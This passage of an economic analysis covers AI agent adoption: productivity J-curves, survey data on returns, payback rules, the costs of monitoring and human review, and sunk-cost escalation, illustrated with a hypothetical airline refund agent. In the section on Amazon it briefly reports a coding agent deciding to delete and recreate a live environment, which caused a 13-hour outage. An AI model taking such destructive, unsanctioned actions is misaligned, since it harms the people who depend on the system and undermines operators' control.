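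Among firms that survived to 2021, those with one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 had about 0.8% more growth in employment over four years, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in revenue per worker. If the two productivity measures are roughly comparable, the extra growth in revenue per worker made up less than a fifth of the earlier 2% loss. The study is good evidence for the dip but weaker evidence for the recovery, because the data end without showing the average adopter rise above its starting level, and the team says it cannot locate the turning point. The later gains are also probably overstated, because the comparison leaves out firms that AI damaged badly enough to close.

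Companies can install an agent faster than a production line, and an airline processing refunds doesn't build up an inventory of unfinished goods. But the airline's older departments have unwritten routines, which an agent could displace just as easily.

### Personal gains and company profits in 2026

The gap that Solow noticed now appears within companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, conducted in May and June 2026. In it, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had added to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Six percent attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its value significant. Yet the share of large organisations using agents beyond the pilot stage had risen from 27% to 40%.

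Both figures can be true. An employee who finishes a report two hours early has become more productive, but the company's profit doesn't rise unless it sells more or pays for fewer hours. Two-thirds of respondents said AI had changed staff numbers little or not at all, so many companies have probably not turned the saved time into lower costs. The thresholds also differ, since any personal improvement counts towards the 80%, while an effect on profit has to be large enough for someone to notice and attribute to AI. The survey covered chatbots and other tools as well as agents.

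In McKinsey's survey, nearly three-quarters of the most successful 6% of respondents said they had fundamentally redesigned their work around AI, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the J-curve, in which gains come more from reorganising work than from buying the technology. But the successful group has only 92 members, and well-run companies may be better at both reorganising and making money. McKinsey also earns fees for helping companies redesign their work.

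US productivity figures are also inconclusive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, reports that output per hour rose 2.1% between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. In March 2026, the Bureau had put average growth over the current business cycle at 2.2% a year, so the latest year was about average. Quarterly rates vary too much to settle the question. Quartz (2026) reported an annual rate of 0.3% for the first quarter, while Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives 3.6% for the third, but only 0.3% in manufacturing.

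In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated that US productivity had grown by 2.7% in 2025 and argued that the country was moving into a "harvest phase". *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) contrasts this with the view of Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment company Apollo, who saw no sign of AI in the national data and wrote "Maybe not" about a J-curve. Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions* reports the later official figure for 2025 as 2.1%. That is still well above the 1.4% average Brynjolfsson gave for the past decade, but the national total does not separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects output per hour.

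### How firms misjudge their gains

Firms could manage late gains more easily if they could forecast them. The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), from Deloitte and the University of Hong Kong, compares the returns that just over 100 executives in mainland China and Hong Kong expected from AI projects with the returns they got.

| Return on investment | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
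| Loss | 0% | 9% |
| Positive, under 10% | 34% | 34% |
| 10% or more | 36% | 22% |
| Not relevant | 30% | 36% |

Nobody expected a loss, and far fewer projects than expected returned 10% or more. The growth of the "not relevant" group could mean that some executives stopped counting returns once these proved disappointing, though Deloitte and HKU attribute it to projects that never developed a measure of success. The sample is small, and executives may misremember their original hopes. The index also doesn't give the projects' ages. If most were new, low returns would fit a J-curve, and the executives misjudged when returns would arrive.

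American finance chiefs show a similar gap. Around the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond and Duke University asked 734 executives how much AI had changed revenue, employment and output per worker. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the change in employment from the change in revenue to calculate an implied productivity gain of 0.6% for 2025. When asked directly about output per worker, the same executives reported an average gain of 1.8% (*AI Survey Appendix*). For 2026, their revenue and employment forecasts implied a gain of 1.8%, while their direct forecast was 3.0%.

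Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delay, since staff work better before customers pay for the results. They point out that the direct gains for 2025 closely match the implied gains for 2026 in all four sectors. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives, so optimism would produce the same match. If AI's contribution had risen from 0.6% to 1.8% and nothing else had changed, national productivity growth should have increased by about a percentage point. It was 2.1% both in 2025 and in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Other influences may have hidden an increase, but the national data so far do not support the forecast.

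A long delay before gains appear makes most sense where firms are building a lot, but the median firm in this survey planned to spend only $35,000 on AI in 2026, on revenue of $46 million. Even if each of those dollars came with eleven dollars of hidden work, the total would be less than 1% of revenue. A firm that has only bought a few subscriptions can't have large gains still to come.

Firms also overestimate how soon AI will reduce staff. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. An airline that budgets for early job cuts from its refund agent could therefore miss its target even if the agent works well.

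### Why a delayed gain encourages early release

The J-curve gives a firm a reason to start early, because each year of delay in the refund example postpones the peak by a year. Some of the necessary learning also requires real customers, because staff can't find out which of the agent's refunds to check until the agent is handling a normal mix of requests. A manager who believes in the curve may therefore release an immature agent to get through the dip sooner.

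The J-curve is a better reason to prepare early than to release early, because much of the set-up work needs no live agent. The airline can clean its booking data, write down its fare rules and train its staff before any customer uses the agent. It would still lose the same 12 units of output in the first year, but it would not send any refunds to the wrong account.

New models weaken the argument further. Suppose a much better agent arrives at the end of year 3 and makes all the earlier set-up work useless. The airline will have lost 12 units in the first year and 5 in the second, gained 1 in the third, and missed the years when it expected to profit. How much of the work would carry over to a new model therefore matters as much here as the length of the dip. Tewari's model of waiting centres on the same question.

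The curve also makes it harder to decide when to stop using an agent. By the end of year 2, the airline has lost 17 units of output, but withdrawing the agent then would be a mistake because the set-up work already done will bring in another 22 units if the agent stays on. A failing agent could produce the same results in its first two years.

Suppose the airline thinks there is a 70% chance that the agent is worth keeping, and that 95% of failing agents reduce productivity in their first year. If only 20% of good agents also did so, a bad first year would lower the chance to 33%, and the airline would have good reason to withdraw the agent. But if 80% of good agents reduce productivity at first, a bad year lowers the chance only to 66%, which gives the airline almost no new information about whether to keep it.

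This undermines one of the main reasons for releasing early, that use exposes faults in time for the firm to withdraw the agent. A firm that expects a dip and judges its agent only by financial results should therefore be more reluctant to release early.

Some firms keep investing despite the uncertainty. In the McKinsey survey, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to increase its AI investment in the next year, although far fewer had seen any profit from it. Others seem to lose patience. About a third of the executives in the Deloitte-HKU survey named a lack of immediate or viable results as a reason for AI underperforming, and according to the report, backers can withdraw support before a project has had time to produce results. How long a firm will wait depends partly on the payback period it demands.

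### Telling a temporary dip from a failing agent

If a firm can explain any bad result as the dip in the J-curve, no result can count against an agent. Factories took a generation to benefit from electricity, so managers attached to a failing project can use the same theory to excuse almost any delay. The J-curve is a useful forecast only if the firm says beforehand how deep the dip should be and when it should end, and the end has to come well before the agent is obsolete.

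The firm can also use a simple record of staff time to tell, in the first year, whether output fell because of set-up work or because the agent is failing. In year 1 of the refund example, 12 people do set-up work and the other 88 produce 88 units, so output per person on ordinary work is unchanged. If a failing agent caused the same 12% fall, all 100 people would be processing refunds and producing 0.88 units each.

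| What the firm can observe | Temporary dip | Failing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | Goes into training and new procedures, then declines | Goes into correcting the agent, month after month |
| Errors on similar requests | Fall as staff fix their causes | Stay level, or the same ones return |
| Later departments to adopt | Have a shorter dip than the first | Go through the same dip again |
| Productivity after set-up work ends | Rises above the old level | Stays below it |

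None of these signs is foolproof. Disruption of the kind McElheran and colleagues describe can slow down staff who do no set-up work, so output per person may fall for a while even with a good agent. Managers can also label error correction as training. The error rate is harder to explain away, because moving staff to set-up work doesn't cause the agent to make more mistakes. If an agent still regularly sends refunds to the wrong people in its eighth month, an investment phase doesn't explain the errors.

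A recovery can also mislead. If the airline's productivity rises in year 3, the cause may be a better model that any airline could have bought that year without going through the dip. To find out whether the early start helped, the airline would need to compare itself with similar airlines that waited, or keep some of its own offices from using the agent for the first two years. The J-curve may also not appear at all. In the study of ERP software by Hitt and colleagues, productivity rose during installation and fell afterwards, the opposite of a J.

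## How payback horizons shape spending on safety and monitoring

Paying for monitoring is an investment, as is accepting a dip in productivity. The airline pays for monitoring software and reviewers straight away, but it benefits gradually, by avoiding wrong refunds over the agent's working life. How much monitoring a firm buys therefore depends partly on how soon it wants its money back.

The simplest way to judge an investment is by its payback period, the time until the savings equal the cost. A firm with a 12-month payback rule approves only projects that earn back their cost within a year. The rule does not count anything a project earns after that.

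Net present value includes those later earnings. It is today's value of all the savings a project will bring, minus its cost:

$$NPV=-C+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{S_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

Here $C$ is the upfront cost, $S_t$ is the saving in year $t$, $T$ is the number of years and $r$ is the yearly discount rate. At a rate of 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today. The hurdle rate is the lowest yearly return at which a firm will approve an investment. A firm can apply it by setting $r$ to the hurdle rate and approving any investment with a positive net present value. Textbooks recommend a hurdle rate equal to the firm's cost of capital, which is the average return its lenders and shareholders require.

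### Monitoring under a 12-month rule

Suppose a monitoring system for the refund agent costs $250,000 and prevents $150,000 of expected losses a year for three years. At a hurdle rate of 25%, those savings are worth $120,000, $96,000 and $76,800 today, a total of $292,800, which is $42,800 more than the system costs. The system would pass any hurdle rate up to about 36%. An airline with a 12-month payback rule would still turn it down, because it takes 20 months to pay back.

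The same airline would approve a $250,000 project that brings in $260,000 in the first year and nothing afterwards, such as connecting the agent to a booking system that is about to be retired. That project pays back in less than 12 months, but at a discount rate of 10% it loses $13,600.

If a project yields equal savings for three years, any payback limit on it is equivalent to a hurdle rate, the minimum annual return a firm will accept. A 12-month limit is equivalent to a hurdle rate of 84%, because a project that just meets it costs one year's savings and returns that amount in each of the three years.

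| Payback limit | Equally strict hurdle rate |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 84% |
| 18 months | 45% |
| 24 months | 23% |
| 36 months | 0% |

A short payback limit makes more sense if the monitoring system might not last. Suppose there is a 40% chance each year that the airline will switch to a new agent that the system can't monitor. At a 10% discount rate, the expected savings are worth only about $1,000 more than the system costs. Agents change fast enough for this to be a serious concern, so some firms that reject monitoring on payback grounds may be making a reasonable decision, even though a payback limit is a crude test. An airline could reduce the risk by buying monitoring that works with agents from several developers.

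The savings from monitoring are also harder to observe than the returns on most investments. The $150,000 of expected losses could be a steady trickle of wrong refunds or a 3% chance each year of a $5 million payment error. In the second case, there is a 91% chance that no such error would happen in three years even without monitoring. A manager who asks after 12 months how much the system has saved will almost always hear that it has saved nothing.

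### How high firms set their hurdle rates

Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected hurdle rates from the calls on which executives discuss results with investors and analysts. Their team read 74,000 paragraphs of transcripts from 2002 to 2021 and obtained data on about 2,500 large firms in 20 countries. The average hurdle rate was 15.7%, but firms estimated their own cost of capital at only 8.4% on average. The software company Intuit, for instance, said in 2014 that its capital cost 9% or 9.5% and that it required a 15% return.

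The difference between those averages exaggerates firms' caution. Many firms leave head-office costs out of their project calculations and raise the hurdle rate to make up for it. Among firms that Gormsen and Huber could be sure had counted all such costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5%. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), a later summary of their research, puts the average gap between hurdle rates and the cost of capital at 3 percentage points.

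In the US, the gap between firms' hurdle rates and their cost of capital grew from 3 percentage points in 2002 to 5 in 2020, partly because capital became cheaper while hurdle rates stayed much the same. Most firms change their hurdle rate less than once every five years. A gap one point wider was associated with an investment rate 0.8 points lower over the following year.

Some evidence points to a smaller gap. In a survey described in the Association for Financial Professionals' *Calibrate your hurdle rate with the latest research on cost of capital*, 62% of organisations used the cost of capital as their standard hurdle rate, and 38% set a higher rate to allow for extra risk. The firms in Gormsen and Huber's data are unusually large, and firms may be more likely to mention their hurdle rates to investors when those rates are high.

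A gap of this size would rarely stop a firm from buying useful monitoring. The system in the example is worth about $134,000 more than it costs at a rate of 8.4%, and about $88,000 more at 15.7%. Hurdle rates hold back slightly profitable investments, including some agents, but a strict payback deadline can block even a very profitable one.

Competition doesn't always make firms demand higher returns. Gormsen and Huber found that the gap between the returns firms require and their cost of capital had grown since 2002 mainly at firms with more market power. A firm in a competitive market can't hold out for high returns for long, because its rivals will take on the projects it refuses. An airline with many competitors may therefore be under more pressure to release an agent early, but require a lower return on spending to monitor it.

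### How long firms expect to wait for AI

In *Presidential Address*, Graham (2022) surveyed chief financial officers and found that many firms, especially small ones, still rely more on payback than on net present value. The officers thought their companies' plans were reliable only two years ahead.

Graham partly defends such rules on the grounds that managers' forecasts are often too confident. In the US, 28% of firms had 2019 revenue below a level that their finance chief had thought there was only a 10% chance of falling below. A firm that approves only projects with a large margin for error will lose less when a forecast is wrong. This defence applies better to agents, whose benefits firms have already overestimated, than to monitoring, which is most valuable when the forecast for the agent was too optimistic.

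AI projects seem to take longer to pay off than firms usually allow. Deloitte's *AI ROI* surveyed 1,854 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East in August and September 2025. Most said a typical use of AI took two to four years to produce a satisfactory return, whereas firms expect technology investments to do so in 7 to 12 months. Only 6% reported payback in under a year. Among those using agents, 10% were seeing significant returns, half expected returns within three years, and another third expected to wait three to five years.

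The 7-to-12-month figure comes from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, not from Deloitte's survey. A "satisfactory" return is also a higher standard than payback, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The comparison still suggests that a firm applying its usual deadline would reject most AI projects.

Most firms evidently don't apply a strict payback rule to AI investment. In Deloitte's survey, 85% had increased their AI investment over the previous year and 91% planned to increase it again. One executive explained, "If we do not do it, someone else will." Graham similarly notes that strategic considerations sometimes override the formal rules, and that managers may use a net present value calculation to justify a decision they have already made.

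Executives who treat the agent as strategic but its monitoring as an ordinary expense may exempt only the agent from the payback rule. None of these surveys tested this, but it would explain how a firm could wait four years for an agent to pay off and still refuse a monitoring system that pays off in 20 months. The obvious remedy is to approve the two together. If the airline can't safely run the agent without monitoring, the proposal for the agent should include the cost of monitoring.

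Boards seem to be getting less patient. ITPro's *'AI is no longer about experiments. It is about results'* reports a 2025 survey of senior leaders in the UK and the US by the software firm Emergn. Of those surveyed, 34% said AI projects were taking longer than expected, often while boards pressed them to meet deadlines, and 57% said expectations were growing faster than their organisation's ability to deliver. Every respondent expected a return within two years. Unanimity is unusual in a survey and suggests the question or the sample was narrow. But if many boards expect a return within two years and most projects need two to four, many managers will look for costs to cut before the project has paid off.

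Leaders under pressure to show returns can still be concerned about risk. In KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026), 87% of leaders at asset managers and private equity firms named pressure to show value to investors or the board as a top influence on their AI strategy, and 91% named concerns about data security, privacy and risk.

### What managers cut to meet an earnings target

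Listed companies also have a shorter deadline, because investors compare their profit each quarter with a forecast. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, asked 401 financial executives what their company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it seemed likely to miss its earnings target. About 80% said it would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said it would delay a new project even at a small loss of value. Among technology companies, the figures were 90% and 72%. Across the survey, 78% of executives would give up some of the company's economic value for smoother earnings.

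These answers suggest that earnings pressure can delay new agents and reduce supervision of existing ones. A new refund agent costs money before it saves any, so an airline that is about to miss its target has a reason to postpone the launch. Monitoring an agent that is already running is more like maintenance, because the airline can cut it this quarter and probably won't see the consequences until later.

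Share prices can fall sharply when a company narrowly misses its earnings target, because investors suspect that a company unable to find a few extra cents of profit has hidden problems. Managers also worry about their careers, and one told Graham and colleagues, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." According to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, a summary from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Rajgopal partly blamed the executives' choices on the accounting scandals of the time and the law that followed them. Executives had become so wary of adjusting the accounts, even legally, that they preferred to put off maintenance and profitable projects.

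The survey is more than twenty years old, only about one in ten of the executives approached took part, and the question was hypothetical. It also didn't ask about software monitoring. An airline that spends little on monitoring compared with its total profit would gain almost nothing by cutting it. The risk of cuts is greater at a firm where staff review a large share of the agent's work, because the reviewers' wages are big enough to affect the quarter's results.

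### Why a short horizon does not always bring release forward

In the one-firm model of release by Choi and colleagues, whether an impatient firm releases its agent sooner depends on whether it can withdraw the agent. The weight on second-period money, $\delta$, is 0 for a manager who cares only about the current quarter and 1 for a manager who cares equally about the next quarter.

The table shows how the limit for immediate release changes with $\delta$, keeping $L=3$ and $\beta=0.8$ from the earlier example.

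| Weight on the second period ($\delta$) | Limit if the firm can withdraw the agent | Limit if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.270 | 0.192 |
| 1 | 0.294 | 0.156 |

If the firm can withdraw the agent, patience makes it more willing to release early, because it values what it will learn in time for the second period. At a 27% risk of a fault, for example, the airline's patient manager releases the agent at once and the impatient one never does. If the firm can't withdraw the agent, patience makes it less willing to release early, because it also considers losses in the second period. In that case, at a 20% risk of a fault, the patient manager tests the agent first and the impatient one releases it at once.

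Impatience can also lead a firm to give up on an agent. At a 40% risk, testing first is worth 0.36 of a period's savings to a fully patient firm. If the test costs 0.1, a firm with a discount factor $\delta$ below about 0.28 won't pay for it. Immediate release would lose money at that risk, so the firm drops an agent that a more patient firm would have tested and probably released.

Among firms that can withdraw an agent after release, more patient firms release earlier if monitoring catches more faults than the pre-release test would, and later if monitoring catches fewer.

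The horizon has a stronger effect on whether the firm wants monitoring at all. Suppose the airline has released an agent with a 20% risk of a fault, and monitoring has an 80% chance of exposing the fault in time to withdraw the agent. For a fully patient airline, monitoring avoids expected second-period losses of $0.2\times0.8\times3=0.48$, or almost half a period's savings, but a manager who cares only about the first period places no value on avoiding them. A short horizon may therefore leave the agent unmonitored even if it has little effect on the release date.

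Ordinary discounting has almost no effect on these limits. At a yearly hurdle rate of 15.7%, money received next quarter is worth about 96% of money received now, which lowers the reversible limit only from 0.294 to 0.292. Only a much stronger pressure, such as a manager's expectation of changing jobs or a quarterly target the company is about to miss, would bring $\delta$ close to 0.

### How much human review is worth paying for

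Most of the cost of monitoring may be labor. Suppose an airline's AI refund agent saves $5 on each case but gets 4% of cases wrong, and each error costs the airline $50. Errors cost an average of $2 a case, so the airline's net gain is $3 a case.

If staff check every refund at a cost of $2.50 each and catch 80% of the errors, the remaining errors cost $0.40 a case and the airline's gain falls to $2.10. Suppose instead that the airline can identify and check only the riskiest fifth of cases, which contain 70% of the errors. The checks then cost $0.50 a case, averaged over all cases, and catch 56% of all errors. The remaining errors cost $0.88 a case, and the gain rises to $3.62.

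A check is worth making when it costs less than the chance of an error multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers catch and the cost of an error. With these numbers, the chance of an error has to be above 6.25%. It is 14% in the riskiest fifth and 1.5% in the rest. If errors cost more, the airline should check more.

| Cost of an error | Gain per case with no review | Reviewing the riskiest fifth | Reviewing every case |
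|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $3.00 | $3.62 | $2.10 |
| $100 | $1.00 | $2.74 | $1.70 |
| $250 | −$5.00 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

These figures include only the airline's own losses, so the right amount of review is higher if customers or other outsiders also bear losses.

The result also depends on how well the airline can pick out risky cases. Checking a random fifth would reduce the gain to $2.82, which is worse than checking nothing. Selective review pays only if the riskiest fifth contains at least 31% of the errors. An agent's own confidence may be a poor guide, as the tests on GAIA suggested, but the airline can use simpler signs such as a large refund, an international booking or a recently changed bank account. If reviewers lose focus and catch only 40% of the errors in the cases they check, the gain from selective review drops to $3.06, barely more than with no review.

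A payback rule can distort the choice of whether to review an agent's work when errors come to light late. Suppose an airline's agent cost $1 million to install and handles 400,000 cases a year. If the airline counts every loss, the agent pays back in 10 months without review and just over 8 with selective review. But if customers don't complain until the second year, the agent appears in the first year's accounts to pay back in 6 months without review and nearly 7 with it. A manager who has to show the fastest payback would leave out the reviewers, although they increase the airline's profit.

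### How firms monitor their agents now

Most firms with agents keep people involved. In a 2026 survey of 951 companies by the consultancy Bain, only 7% were running fully autonomous agents. The most common arrangement, at 38%, was to require human approval. Another 32% let agents work within set limits and called in a person for exceptions, similar to the selective review in the example.

Bain regards this oversight as appropriate but warns that some firms justified their agents by counting on the savings from full automation. If the airline's proposal assumed $5 a case with no reviewers and no errors, the projected payback period was 6 months. With a person approving every refund, payback takes more than 14 months and misses a 12-month deadline. The manager then has a reason to remove the reviewers, even if the agent is no safer than before.

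Bain also found that 50% of companies that met their savings targets let agents work within set limits or with even more freedom, compared with 38% of companies that missed. Removing human approval may have produced some of those savings. Companies may just as plausibly have given more freedom to agents that had already proved reliable, in which case a struggling firm that copied them would only get more errors.

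KPMG surveyed 204 leaders of American organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion and found that 66% had monitoring dashboards, 61% had approval processes, and only 26% had a full, real-time view of what their AI systems cost to run. KPMG reported these figures as evidence about cost control, so some of the dashboards may track spending rather than errors. The 26% figure also casts doubt on many payback calculations, since a firm that doesn't know what its agent costs can't know when the agent will pay for itself.

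Firms with better results from AI tend to manage it more formally. According to KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), 86% of organisations with established returns had a formal management system that covered several departments or the whole enterprise, compared with 31% of those still experimenting. This doesn't show that better management produced the returns, because an organisation with a few small experiments has less to manage, and one with a profitable agent can more easily afford to supervise it. KPMG also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells advice on managing AI.

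Some firms have recently become more cautious. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reported two surveys by the technology site VentureBeat on whether organisations let agents change live systems after automated checks, without human review. Among organisations that used autonomous agents, the share that allowed this or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

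Differences in who answered probably explain part of such a large swing within a month. VentureBeat surveyed a different group of volunteers each time, and the August group had only 140 people, more of whom made the final decision on AI purchases. But the figure fell just as clearly among final decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

One likely reason for caution is that tests miss problems. Among August respondents whose organisations tested before release, 61% said that in the past year at least one agent or other AI feature had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. The 61% is not a failure rate per agent, because it includes any firm with one bad release, even if fifty others succeeded.

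The firms in this survey also do not appear to be neglecting monitoring. When asked which type of reliability spending would grow most over the next year, 30% chose human review and 26% chose tools for monitoring agents in live use. Only 11% expected no increase. These were plans made in August, not budgets, and the executives surveyed by Graham and colleagues would consider cutting this kind of spending in a bad quarter.

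### Amazon's extra sign-off

Amazon added human review after a run of outages. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes a *Financial Times* report on a briefing note for engineers in Amazon's retail business. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. It also said safeguards for some new uses of AI were not yet fully established. Junior and mid-level engineers would now need a more senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change they made.

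In a separate incident in December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro, the company's own coding agent, change a tool that customers use to calculate costs. According to people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Orosz argues that the engineers were responsible, as they had apparently given the agent too much access. A limit on what the agent could delete might have prevented the outage and would have cost almost nothing to run, whereas senior sign-off takes time on every change.

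The newspaper's account does not establish how many of the retail outages AI caused, or whether the new rule reduced them. But the rule is easy to justify on cost. If a review takes $50 of a senior engineer's time and catches half of the dangerous changes, it pays for itself if at least one change in 10,000 would otherwise cause a million-dollar outage. Amazon also applied the rule selectively, judging risk by the engineer's experience. That will miss some faults, since senior engineers can also give an agent too much access.

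Orosz contrasts Amazon with Anthropic, whose Claude website had a fault that deleted the first words a customer typed while the page was loading. Anthropic fixed it within three days of a public complaint. Orosz thinks moving quickly with acceptable quality makes business sense for Anthropic because it is growing fast and can fix faults after launch. The fault was a nuisance and easy to reverse, so going ahead with the release would also make sense under the release model. Better monitoring would still have helped, because the fault affected paying customers on every visit and the company apparently didn't notice it until someone complained.

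Some companies also give engineers reasons to put speed ahead of checking. Orosz reports that Meta considers engineers' level of AI use in their performance reviews, and that Uber found its heaviest AI users submitted 52% more code changes than other engineers. Uber's figure doesn't measure whether the changes worked, so by that measure a senior engineer who spends the morning checking other people's changes looks less productive than one who spends it submitting unchecked code.

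## Why failing agents are kept running and what it costs to withdraw them

Monitoring protects a firm only if someone acts on what it finds. In the release model by Choi and colleagues, a firm withdraws a faulty agent as soon as the fault appears. At a real airline, the decision may fall to the manager who proposed the refund agent, spent a million dollars on it and promised the board that it would work.

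That million dollars is a sunk cost, meaning money or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. Suppose the airline needs another $300,000 to finish the agent, but now expects the finished agent to save only $200,000. Finishing would leave it $1.1 million down instead of $1 million, so it should stop, however much it has already spent. Researchers call it escalation of commitment when a firm puts more resources into a project after evidence that it is failing.

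### Experiments with theatre tickets and aeroplanes

People find it hard to ignore money they have already spent. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested this at Ohio University's theatre by selling season tickets at three randomly assigned prices: the full $15, $2 off or $7 off. Once buyers had their tickets, the price should not have affected how often they went. But over the first five plays, those who had paid in full used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

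Randomizing the prices makes this a well-controlled test, but the evidence is weak. Each group had fewer than 20 people, and the differences were statistically significant in a one-sided test but would not have been in the usual two-sided one. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount, which is odd if larger sunk costs have stronger effects.

A second experiment is closer to a firm's decision. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running a company that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar, when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% of the money. When the company had not yet started the project, only 10 of 60 said they would spend $1 million on such a plane, and another 10 of 60 said they would spend $10 million.

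Some of that gap could be sensible, because the first group could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million, whereas the others had to pay the full price of whatever they got. But in a repeat of the experiment, the students who had already invested were also more optimistic. They gave the plane a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among those starting from nothing. Students who had taken economics courses were just as prone to the sunk cost effect.

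Arkes and Blumer suggest that people continue because stopping would mean admitting that they had wasted money. They also draw on prospect theory, which holds that people particularly dislike a loss that is certain, and that someone who has already lost a lot feels a further loss less keenly. Stopping makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of recovering it.

### How often software projects escalate

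Students deciding about imaginary planes have nothing at stake. Keil, Mann and Rai (2000), in *Why Software Projects Escalate*, looked for the same behaviour in real organisations by surveying American information systems auditors, whose job includes checking software projects. They sent 2,231 questionnaires and received 579 replies. About 70% of the auditors, chosen at random, received questions about a troubled project that kept getting resources when they thought the organisation should have stopped or redirected it. The rest received questions about a completed project that they had never thought of stopping.

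The estimate of how common escalation was comes from the 361 respondents with experience of at least three years and five projects. On average, these auditors said that 1.92 of their last five projects, or 38%, had escalated. They put the share at 30% across their careers and 38% across the industry. The paper's figure of 30% to 40% therefore summarizes auditors' opinions. It could be too high if firms send auditors mainly to troubled projects, or too low if firms that employ auditors are unusually careful.

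Escalation lasted 21 months on average. Of the escalated projects, 23% ended up complete and successful, compared with 84% of those that did not escalate. Among projects that went over budget, the average overrun was 156% for escalated projects and 18% for non-escalated ones.

Keil and colleagues then tested four theories of why managers persist. For each theory, they asked auditors whether the main decision-maker had shown certain signs, and estimated how much each sign raised the odds that a project had escalated, controlling for project size. They also checked how well each theory classified 80 projects left out of the estimates.

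| Theory | Why a manager persists | Strongest sign in the survey | Increase in odds | Escalated projects identified | Other projects identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | To defend an earlier decision | Stopping would mean losing face | 3.6 times | 87% | 43% |
| Prospect theory | Stopping makes a loss certain | Manager cited past spending | 4.2 times | 83% | 38% |
| Agency theory | The manager's interests differ from the firm's | Manager hid or softened bad news | 7.3 times | 68% | 60% |
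| Approach avoidance | The goal seems close | Manager said the end was near or the project had come too far to quit | 21.3 times | 72% | 81% |

Nearness to completion best distinguished escalated projects from smooth ones. Its overall accuracy was 75%, only slightly better than the roughly 73% achieved by labelling every project "escalated", but it identified projects of both kinds. The theories based on self-justification and past spending mislabelled most of the smooth projects.

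However, the comparison leaves out troubled projects that managers stopped. The survey covered troubled projects that continued and smooth projects that nobody wanted to stop. A manager has little reason to say "we have come too far to quit" unless someone has suggested quitting, so some of the 21-fold increase must reflect trouble itself, not the decision to persist. The auditors also knew how each project had turned out and found it hard to separate nearness to completion from past spending. One question about having "too much invested to quit" overlapped so heavily with the completion questions that the team dropped it.

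The results are good evidence that persistence with doubtful projects is common, but weaker evidence about why it happens. Almost a quarter of the escalated projects succeeded, so persistence was not always a mistake.

### The agent that is almost ready

A software team's estimate of its progress often climbs to 90% and then barely moves, sometimes for half the life of the project. Keil and colleagues call this the "90% complete" syndrome. Agent projects seem especially prone to it. Suppose the airline will release its refund agent when the error rate reaches 0.5%. The rate starts at 32% and halves with each month of work, so the job takes six months. After three months, the rate is 4%. The team has removed 28 of the 31.5 percentage points it set out to remove, so it can truthfully report that the agent is 89% ready, even though half the work remains.

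Rabanser and colleagues expect reliability to improve in roughly this pattern, with each further reduction in errors as hard as the last. A manager who hears "89% ready" every few weeks may keep approving another month, or may lose patience and release the agent with an error rate eight times the target. Keil and colleagues studied only decisions to continue a project, but the wish to be finished could plausibly also lead managers to release the product.

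Being close to finishing is sometimes a good reason to continue. If the airline needs only $50,000 more to finish an agent that will save $200,000, it should pay, even if starting the project was a mistake. The decision should depend on the remaining cost and the expected savings rather than the percentage completed.

### When past spending is a reason to continue

*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that people often act rationally when they consider sunk costs, because past spending can provide information, affect reputations or limit what they can afford to do next.

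The information can favor either keeping the agent or withdrawing it, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the refund agent has a serious fault, and the airline thinks there is an 80% chance that its engineers can fix it. In one case, the engineers have a list of six equally likely causes and can check one a month. In the other, they try ideas as they think of them, and if the fault is fixable, they have a 30% chance of fixing it in any given month.

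| Months spent without success | Chance of a fix next month, using the list | Chance of a fix next month, trying new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 24% |
| 3 | 22% | 17% |
| 5 | 40% | 12% |

If the airline has the list, each failed month rules out one cause and makes success in the next month more likely, so stopping after five months would mean giving up just before its best chance. If it doesn't, each failed month is more evidence that the fault can't be fixed. An outsider who saw only the bills for those five months couldn't tell whether they were a reason to continue or to stop.

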